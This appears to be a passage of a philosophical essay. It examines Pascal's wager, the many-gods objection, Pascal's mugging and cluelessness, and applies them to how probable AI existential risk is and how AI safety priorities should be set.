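Mormonism and Hinduism each come to 1.2, Christianity to 0.9 and everything else to 0.6, so Peter should choose Islam. The method handles hell easily, because an eternity of pain is a negative number in each period.

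It also shows how probable a skeptic-favoring hypothesis must be to make atheism the better choice. Gregory Mougin and Elliott Sober suggested that unknown laws of nature might give atheists eternal pleasure and theists eternal pain, a hypothesis that Jackson and Rogers call "Atheism+". Suppose Peter transfers a probability of *x* from ordinary atheism to Atheism+ and gives it the same rewards and penalties as Islam. Choosing atheism is then worth 0.6 + 10*x* per period, and choosing Islam is worth 1.5 − 20*x*. If *x* is 0.001, atheism is worth 0.61 and Islam 1.48. Atheism is worth more than Islam only when *x* exceeds 0.03, the probability that Peter gives to Islam.

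Jackson and Rogers accept that whether this argument supports Christianity now depends on the odds. They want only to show that people have reason to pay special attention to infinite consequences. They also admit that the table can't include every possible god, but reply that every decision requires leaving some possibilities out. That is true, but in ordinary decisions the omitted possibilities seldom have enough at stake to change the answer. Saka's objection to leaving them out still applies when the stakes are infinite.

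Weighing probabilities also creates a theological problem. If a half chance of salvation is worth less than certain salvation, then multiplying the value of salvation changes it, and a greater value seems possible. Hájek objects that Pascal regarded salvation as the best thing possible. Jackson and Rogers would give up that doctrine before the judgment about the two heavens. This is a reasonable choice for someone deciding what to do, though perhaps not for someone defending Pascal's own argument.

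### The gap between two gods

Duncan prefers to replace infinity with an arbitrarily large finite number, *H* for heaven. Let *c* be the probability of a Christian-favoring god and *s* the probability of a skeptic-favoring god, with *f*₁ to *f*₄ standing for ordinary finite values:

| | Christian-favoring god (*c*) | Skeptic-favoring god (*s*) | Neither (1 − *c* − *s*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe | *H* | *f*₁ | *f*₂ |
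| Withhold belief | *f*₃ | *H* | *f*₄ |

The expected utility of belief is *cH* + *sf*₁ + (1 − *c* − *s*)*f*₂. The expected utility of withholding belief is *cf*₃ + *sH* + (1 − *c* − *s*)*f*₄. Subtracting the second from the first gives

(*c* − *s*)*H* − *K*,

where *K* collects all the finite terms and represents the net worldly cost of believing. Belief is therefore the better bet only if

*c* − *s* > *K*/*H*.

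Duncan's own table also includes a Muslim-favoring god, who adds only finite amounts to this comparison. Because *H* is so large, *K*/*H* is practically zero, and belief is the better choice whenever the Christian-favoring god is even slightly more probable.

Suppose *H* is 10¹² and *K* is 100. The gap must exceed 100/10¹², or one in ten billion. If *c* is 0.0006 and *s* is 0.0004, the gap is 0.0002, and belief is ahead by (0.0002 × 10¹²) − 100 = 199,999,900 units. If we swap the two probabilities, belief is behind by 200,000,100 units.

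Suppose that a person can say only that each probability lies between 0 and 0.001. The gap could be anything from −0.001 to 0.001, so the advantage of belief could be anything from about minus a billion to plus a billion. The calculation therefore doesn't determine whether belief is better or worse than unbelief. A larger *H* doesn't help, since it increases the possible loss along with the possible gain.

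Duncan's "modest" many-gods objection is that people really are in this position, because they can't responsibly judge either god to be more probable. This supports Saka's conclusion that the wager gives an agnostic no reason to believe in God. But Saka's use of the Professor's God follows the usual approach, which requires only that such a god be possible, whereas Duncan requires a good reason to think that the skeptic-favoring god is no less probable than the other.

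Imprecise probabilities don't provide that reason by themselves. A person might be unsure whether *c* is 0.0001 or 0.0009 but confident that *s* is smaller in either case, so belief would be better throughout the range. Being unable to compare the gods also differs from judging them equally probable. If *c* and *s* were exactly equal, *H* would drop out and only *K* would remain, so unbelief would be better by 100 units in the example, or worse if religion made life on earth happier.

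Some critics object to using a finite *H*. If the probability of God were 1/*H*, the expected value of heaven would be only one unit. Duncan answers that one can choose a larger number. Hájek and Jackson suggest how to choose one that works for everyone. Only finitely many people will ever consider the wager, so one of them assigns God the smallest positive probability, and *H* only needs to be large enough for that person. Hájek had also complained that a God who offers a finite reward could always have offered a better one, and that rival sects might keep promising larger rewards to outdo each other. Duncan replies that the number represents only how far salvation surpasses earthly goods, not how much God gives. His modest objection also doesn't require *H* to be finite, since the tie-breaking rule also makes the choice depend on which god is more probable.

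### Is the skeptic's god as likely?

Duncan admits that the Christian-favoring god has one advantage, because the New Testament is at least some evidence for it and no scripture supports the other god. But he considers this evidence extremely weak because the Gospels contradict each other in places, their writers were not eyewitnesses and wrote decades after the events, and other religions have their own scriptures and miracle stories.

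Duncan counters this with the moral argument that a perfect god would not refuse people salvation because of morally innocent beliefs, so any god who saves only one group is very improbable. The philosopher Philip Quinn had replied that nobody deserves infinite happiness, so a god who withholds it wrongs no one. Duncan compares such a god to a teacher who gives Halloween candy to every child except one with red hair. None of the children deserves candy, but the teacher still treats the red-haired child unfairly. This is a good answer to Quinn, although Duncan grants that it leaves some room for doubt. He therefore gives both gods a positive probability of at most a fraction of 1%.

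The same argument is weaker against the skeptic-favoring god, who at least rewards the intellectual virtue of withholding belief when the evidence is insufficient. Duncan thinks that this advantage offsets the support of scripture, and that nobody can estimate probabilities precisely enough to say which consideration is stronger.

The appeal to precision is the weaker part of the argument. People can often tell which of two tiny probabilities is larger without knowing either one exactly. For example, lightning is more likely than a meteorite to kill someone, though both risks are tiny. Duncan notes that belief would be far better if *c* were 0.00002 and *s* were 0.00001. The two gods' probabilities might still be hard to compare, because scripture and morality favor different gods and there is no obvious way to weigh one against the other.

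A defender of the wager could also appeal to imperfect gods, whose unfairness would not count against their existence. Duncan replies that an imperfect Christian-favoring god would also lose the support of scripture, since Christians worship a perfect God. This reply seems hasty, because if the Gospels are any evidence of a miracle, they are some evidence that a being with unusual powers favored Jesus's followers, whether or not that being is morally perfect. The evidence may be very weak, but there is no similar evidence for an imperfect skeptic-favoring god, and the wager requires only a very small advantage in probability.

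Duncan argues more broadly that a god who saves only Christians makes moral sense only if he has given people enough evidence for Christianity, whereas the canonical wager assumes that he has not. He says many Christian theologians accepted such a god because they thought the evidence was sufficient. Assuming both such a god and insufficient evidence is awkward but not contradictory. Someone might consider the Gospels too weak to justify belief and still think they make a Christian-favoring god a thousand times more probable than a skeptic-favoring one. Under the formula, that person should wager for God. To change their mind, a skeptic would have to persuade them that the Gospels are weaker evidence than they think, or that the moral case against such a god is stronger.

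## The same objection in Pascal's mugging and in setting priorities on AI risk

Duncan replaces infinite rewards with large finite ones, which raise the puzzle of Pascal's mugging. In this puzzle, a stranger's incredible promise or threat seems to make it rational to hand over money. The obvious reply to the mugger closely resembles the many-gods objection, but it is harder to defend when the stakes are finite.

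### A wager without infinity

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are Donald Knuth's notation for numbers too large to write out. 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger.

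Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, had in mind a machine that rates hypotheses by Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor in which each extra bit in a hypothesis's shortest description halves its probability. The mugger's threat has a fairly short description, so its probability, though minute, is far too large to offset the number of deaths. A person would dismiss the threat, but Yudkowsky worried that a machine would multiply the probability by the number of deaths and let the threat override everything else.

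Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the case into a dialogue with smaller numbers. Pascal has 10 livres in his wallet, worth one happy day to him. A mugger who has forgotten his gun claims to have magical powers. Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶) chance that the mugger has these powers and will keep any promise he makes. The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra happy days. The expected utility of paying is (10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸) − 1 = 99 happy days, so Pascal hands over his wallet. He can't object that the later days matter less, because he values 2,000 happy days exactly twice as much as 1,000. He also can't blame the paradoxes of infinity, since everything on offer is finite.

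In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Avram Hiller and Ali Hasan (2023) continue the dialogue by having Pascal lower the probability as the promise grows. He assigns a probability of 1/(10⁶ × (*x* + 1,000)) to the mugger delivering *x* days of bliss, so the expected reward is always less than a millionth of a day. The mugger then introduces a boss who has arranged for 2ˣ other muggers to silently promise the same *x* days. The expected reward now grows without limit as *x* increases, even after Pascal divides it by 1,000 quadrillion to allow for his doubts about the boss. He can instead choose a probability that falls exponentially, but he admits that his only reason is to avoid this result.

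### The opposite mugger

Pascal has a better reply: he has considered only the possibilities that favor paying. Suppose some other being will kill the same 3↑↑↑↑3 people if the victim does pay Yudkowsky's mugger. Paying would then prevent the mugger from killing them but cause the other being to do so. A reader of Yudkowsky's post made the point by asking why refusing should make the deaths more likely rather than less. Hiller and Hasan call their version the "many muggers" response and model it on the many-gods objection. In their dialogue, a passerby asks Pascal to imagine someone who will give him 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss for turning the mugger down.

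Yudkowsky had considered the parallel and did not think it solved the problem. He agreed that rival gods, such as a "Professor God" who admits only atheists to heaven, defeat the original wager. He argued that infinite utilities are all the same size, so it is easy to say that they cancel. But with finite utilities, any difference between the probabilities remains, and the large stakes magnify it.

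Duncan's formula shows how close the probabilities must be. If *a* and *b* are the probabilities that paying and refusing bring the reward *V*, and *K* is the value of the wallet, paying is the better bet only if

*a* − *b* > *K*/*V*.

In Bostrom's case *K* is 1, *V* is 10¹⁸ and *a* is 10⁻¹⁶, so Pascal should pay if *a* exceeds *b* by more than 10⁻¹⁸, which is 1% of *a*. If *b* is half a percent smaller than *a*, the gap is worth half a happy day and Pascal should keep his wallet. But if the mugger multiplies his promise by 1,000 and the probabilities stay the same, the gap is worth 500 happy days. Pascal can now refuse only if the two probabilities match to within one part in 100,000. The mugger can keep raising the promise, so the possibility of an opposite mugger isn't enough to justify refusing, even if he is roughly as likely.

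Hiller and Hasan allow Pascal to set aside a remote possibility only if he can find an opposing one, previously overlooked, that balances it, and not merely because its probability is small. Suppose he worries that the mugger is about to knock him out. One can divide that risk among quadrillions of instants until the chance at any one of them is negligible. But Pascal should still step back, because doing so makes the blow less likely at every instant and doesn't make any matching set of blows more likely.

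### The mugger's word as evidence

The balance looks doubtful because only one of the two muggers is actually present. Bostrom's mugger says that his word must count at least a little in his favor, and a commenter on Yudkowsky's post argued similarly that people keep their word more often than chance. If that is right, *a* is larger than *b*, and a large enough promise will make paying the better bet.

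Hiller and Hasan answer with Bayes' theorem. A being who could grant quadrillions of days of bliss would hardly need Pascal's wallet, whereas an ordinary thief would want it. The attempted mugging is therefore much more probable if the man has no powers, so it is evidence that he has none.

This is a good reason to doubt the mugger, but it doesn't make refusal as promising as payment. Suppose the demand for a wallet makes his powers 1,000 times less likely, from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹⁸. Suppose also that, if he does have them, there is a 10% chance that he rewards payment and a 9% chance that he rewards refusal. Payment is then more likely to be rewarded by 10⁻²⁰. At the original promise, that difference is worth a negligible hundredth of a day, but at 1,000 times the promise it is worth 10 days. The mugger can therefore make up for the doubt about his powers by promising more.

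To justify keeping his wallet, Pascal needs some possibility that favors refusing. Another commenter suggested that a being with such powers might be threatening people merely to test them, which would make the mugger similar to Saka's Professor's God. Hiller and Hasan appeal to all the remote possibilities at once, including every other being who might reward Pascal for refusing. They say he has no reason to think that the possibilities favoring payment have more total expected value than those favoring refusal, or less. That may be true, but it doesn't give him a reason to think the totals are equal.

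### Symmetric and complex cluelessness

In *Cluelessness*, Hilary Greaves (2016) explains when the step to equality is legitimate. She considers the remote effects of ordinary acts. For example, helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which changes who meets whom and which children they conceive, and one of those children may have a dictator among their descendants. The actual effects of helping and not helping almost certainly won't cancel. If each effect is like an independent step forward or back, the typical distance from the starting point grows with the square root of the number of steps.

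Greaves argues that the expected effects do cancel. For every story in which helping the old lady produces a dictator, there is an equally plausible story in which refusing produces one, and a reasonable person gives the two stories equal probability. This relies on a principle of indifference, under which people should assign equal probabilities when their evidence favors neither side. The principle leads to contradictions if applied everywhere. Someone who knows nothing about the color of a book could divide the possibilities into red and not red, which makes red 50% likely, or into a dozen colors, which makes it about 8% likely. Greaves accepts this but thinks the principle is safe where each possibility has an exact counterpart.

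She contrasts these symmetrical cases with what she calls complex cluelessness, where people have reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes bed nets. The nets save children's lives, which also affects the size of the population. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments are not symmetrical, so someone who is agnostic about population can't simply assume they cancel out.

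On this test, the possible muggers are symmetrical until one of them makes an offer. Nobody should give a wallet to a random passerby on the chance of a secret reward, because keeping it might bring the same reward. Once a mugger makes his offer, Pascal has the mugger's word as a reason to hand over the wallet and the suspicion of a test or a trick as a reason to keep it, which is closer to complex cluelessness.

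Cluelessness about gods can be simple or complex. A god who rewards wearing purple slippers has an exact counterpart in one who rewards going without them. Christianity, Islam and Buddhism, which Saka uses as examples, don't match in this way because each has its own scriptures and witnesses. This doesn't affect Saka's argument as long as the rewards are infinite, but it would if they were finite. Duncan's modest objection, which weighs scripture against morality, is a clear case of complex cluelessness.

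Duncan's verdict that the wager is indeterminate also depends on what people in such a position are permitted to do. Greaves represents a clueless person by a set of probability assignments, all compatible with the evidence. One rule she considers permits an act unless some alternative does better on every assignment, so Duncan's agnostic may either believe or not believe. A stricter rule permits an act only if no alternative does better on any assignment. The agnostic may then do neither, since belief and unbelief each do worse on some assignment. The first rule seems preferable, if only because the agnostic has to do one or the other.

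Others think the evidence does favor some gods over others. *Common objections to Pascal's wager* (2012) cites God's hiddenness and our ability to respect evidence as points in favor of a god who shuns believers, but tentatively concludes that all the testimony for gods who want belief outweighs them. The post also mentions the singularity, a hypothetical runaway advance in technology, as a possible source of infinite utility, which would give AI its own column in Pascal's decision table.

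### How small are the probabilities?

Most comparisons between AI and the wager concern whether people who give priority to preventing an AI catastrophe are reasoning as Pascal did. In a debate speech, *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), a critic who considers the evidence for such a catastrophe negligible invokes Pascal's wager. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Dylan Balfour (2021) imagines a mugger in a pub who exploits a descendant of Pascal, an expected utility maximizer, without appealing to magic. The mugger relies instead on research about human extinction and the long-term future, and on the minute chance that an everyday act will affect that future. Saka doesn't discuss AI in his encyclopedia article, and nobody seems to have applied his 2001 article to it, so any parallel with his argument is structural.

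The Substack post *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* rejects the comparison because the probabilities are too large. Its writer asked people who work in AI safety how likely humanity is to go extinct in the next decade, and they gave figures such as 10%, 20%, 50% and occasionally 99%. Yudkowsky, who named Pascal's mugging, doesn't argue from a tiny probability either. His 2025 book with Nate Soares is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where "it" is superintelligence, an AI more capable than any human. In *Book Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a sympathetic reviewer would add only "probably" to the title's claim.

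These are informal estimates from people whose work or writing reflects their alarm. The Substack writer points out that the people who find the evidence alarming are the ones who take jobs in AI safety, and suggests about a 1% chance of extinction. Even that is far higher than the probabilities in Pascal's mugging. With about eight billion people alive, it amounts to 80 million expected deaths, not counting future people.

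Skeptics have given reasons to doubt such figures. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) compares the case for existential risk with the record of 2023–2025 and calls the misalignment of a superintelligence speculative. But "speculative" describes the quality of the evidence, and weak evidence can leave a probability uncertain without making it as small as one in a quadrillion. The record through 2025 also can't settle what to expect from later systems.

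A commenter on the EA Forum copy of *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* thinks it addresses the wrong probability. Some people argue that preventing extinction outweighs every other cause because the future may contain septillions of people. According to the commenter, the probability to question is that this future will happen, and a high risk of extinction lowers it. For example, if humanity faced a 10% chance of extinction every decade, its chance of surviving for 1,000 years would be about one in 38,000. This is a fair criticism of arguments that depend on the distant future, but the commenter agrees that a 10% chance of extinction matters even without those arguments.

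Another reader, who works in AI safety, suggested that the tiny number is the difference one person can make. Hiller and Hasan's example of the knockout blow helps here. If 10,000 people together reduced the chance of extinction by one percentage point, each would account for an average reduction of one in a million, or 8,000 expected lives. A substantial benefit doesn't become Pascalian because many people each contribute a small part of it. This applies only if AI safety work is beneficial, and not everyone agrees that it is.

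### When a safety measure adds a risk

The many-gods objection would apply to AI risk if, for every disaster that a safety measure might prevent, there were another that it might cause. Such opposing possibilities are easy to find when the probabilities are as tiny as those in Pascal's mugging. The Substack writer observes that anyone who acts on a chance of one in a sextillion must also consider whether human extinction might be good because it would let blissfully happy crabs evolve. Hiller and Hasan similarly think at least some of the risks in Balfour's mugging have symmetrical counterparts, so they reject his conclusion that maximizing expected utility would require us to devote even trivial decisions to the long-term future.

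A more serious case concerns alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In *ASI existential risk*, Michael Nielsen (2025) argues that the main danger of superintelligence is the power it would give people, including easier ways to create dangerous technologies, rather than an AI escaping control. He concludes that much alignment work, although well-intentioned, speeds progress toward catastrophic capabilities. A system that reliably does what its users want is less likely to act against them, but it is also a better product, which attracts investment, and a better tool for someone who wants to build a weapon.

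Let *r* be the amount by which a research program lowers the probability of a catastrophe caused by an uncontrolled AI, and *m* the amount by which it raises the probability of one caused by people using AI. If each catastrophe would kill everyone, the program saves (*r* − *m*) × 8 billion expected lives. Suppose *r* is 0.002. If *m* is 0.0005, the program saves 12 million expected lives, but if *m* is 0.003, it adds 8 million expected deaths. This is Duncan's formula without the cost of the research.

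Nielsen's argument differs from an appeal to an opposite mugger because he gives a reason to think that *m* is substantial. His argument also allows particular projects to be judged differently. A method that makes a model more obedient probably makes it more useful to criminals too, but a test that detects whether a model can help build a weapon needn't make the model more capable.

Proposals to stop AI development can increase other risks. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that nuclear powers monitor AI research and threaten military strikes on countries that pursue it. In The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, a reviewer objects that this would be very likely to start a nuclear war. Suppose the policy removes 60% of the risk from AI but adds a 10% chance of a war that kills half of humanity. If AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone, the policy prevents 2.4 billion expected deaths and causes 400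 million. If AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, the policy prevents only 48 million and still causes 400 million. So people may disagree about whether a policy is beneficial only because they disagree about the size of the risk from AI.

### What evidence can rank

People who worry about cluelessness can extend this point with an argument from unawareness. Participants in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, debated the argument in 2025 and 2026. Someone has at least described Nielsen's danger and the reviewer's war, but many consequences of AI policy may be things nobody has thought of or can describe more than vaguely, and it is hard to see how anyone could assign them probabilities. If so, even a precise estimate of *r* and *m* would leave out much of what determines whether a policy does good.

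The natural reply is that evidence can rank AI scenarios but not invented gods. Researchers can test whether a system deceives its users or helps them make weapons, and they can measure how much a training method improves its performance on other tasks. No experiment can test whether a god prefers skeptics. The Substack writer also points out that engineers working on malaria vaccines or new batteries would laugh at the suggestion that their work might kill everyone, while many people developing AI take it seriously. The developers' word is better evidence than the mugger's, since they know something about the technology and he offers only his claim. But they aren't wholly disinterested, because a reputation for building something dangerously powerful may help a company raise money.

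Ranking AI risks by evidence can put other harms ahead of extinction. *Humanity in the Age of AI* ranks job losses and the concentration of power above misalignment because people can already observe them. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) likewise recommends addressing more urgent harms first because resources are limited. Neither ranking is enough to decide how to spend the money, since a less certain harm may still be larger. But this is an ordinary disagreement about priorities, and new evidence about AI systems could change someone's mind.

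The reply is weaker for people who support AI safety mainly for the sake of the distant future. Tests of present systems may show that a policy makes a catastrophe less likely in the next ten years, but they provide little evidence about whether the society that survives will be better in 10,000 years than the one that would have existed without the policy. Greaves's symmetry doesn't clearly apply to these long-term effects, because a policy that changes who controls AI could systematically affect later generations, and people have reasons to expect both good and bad effects.
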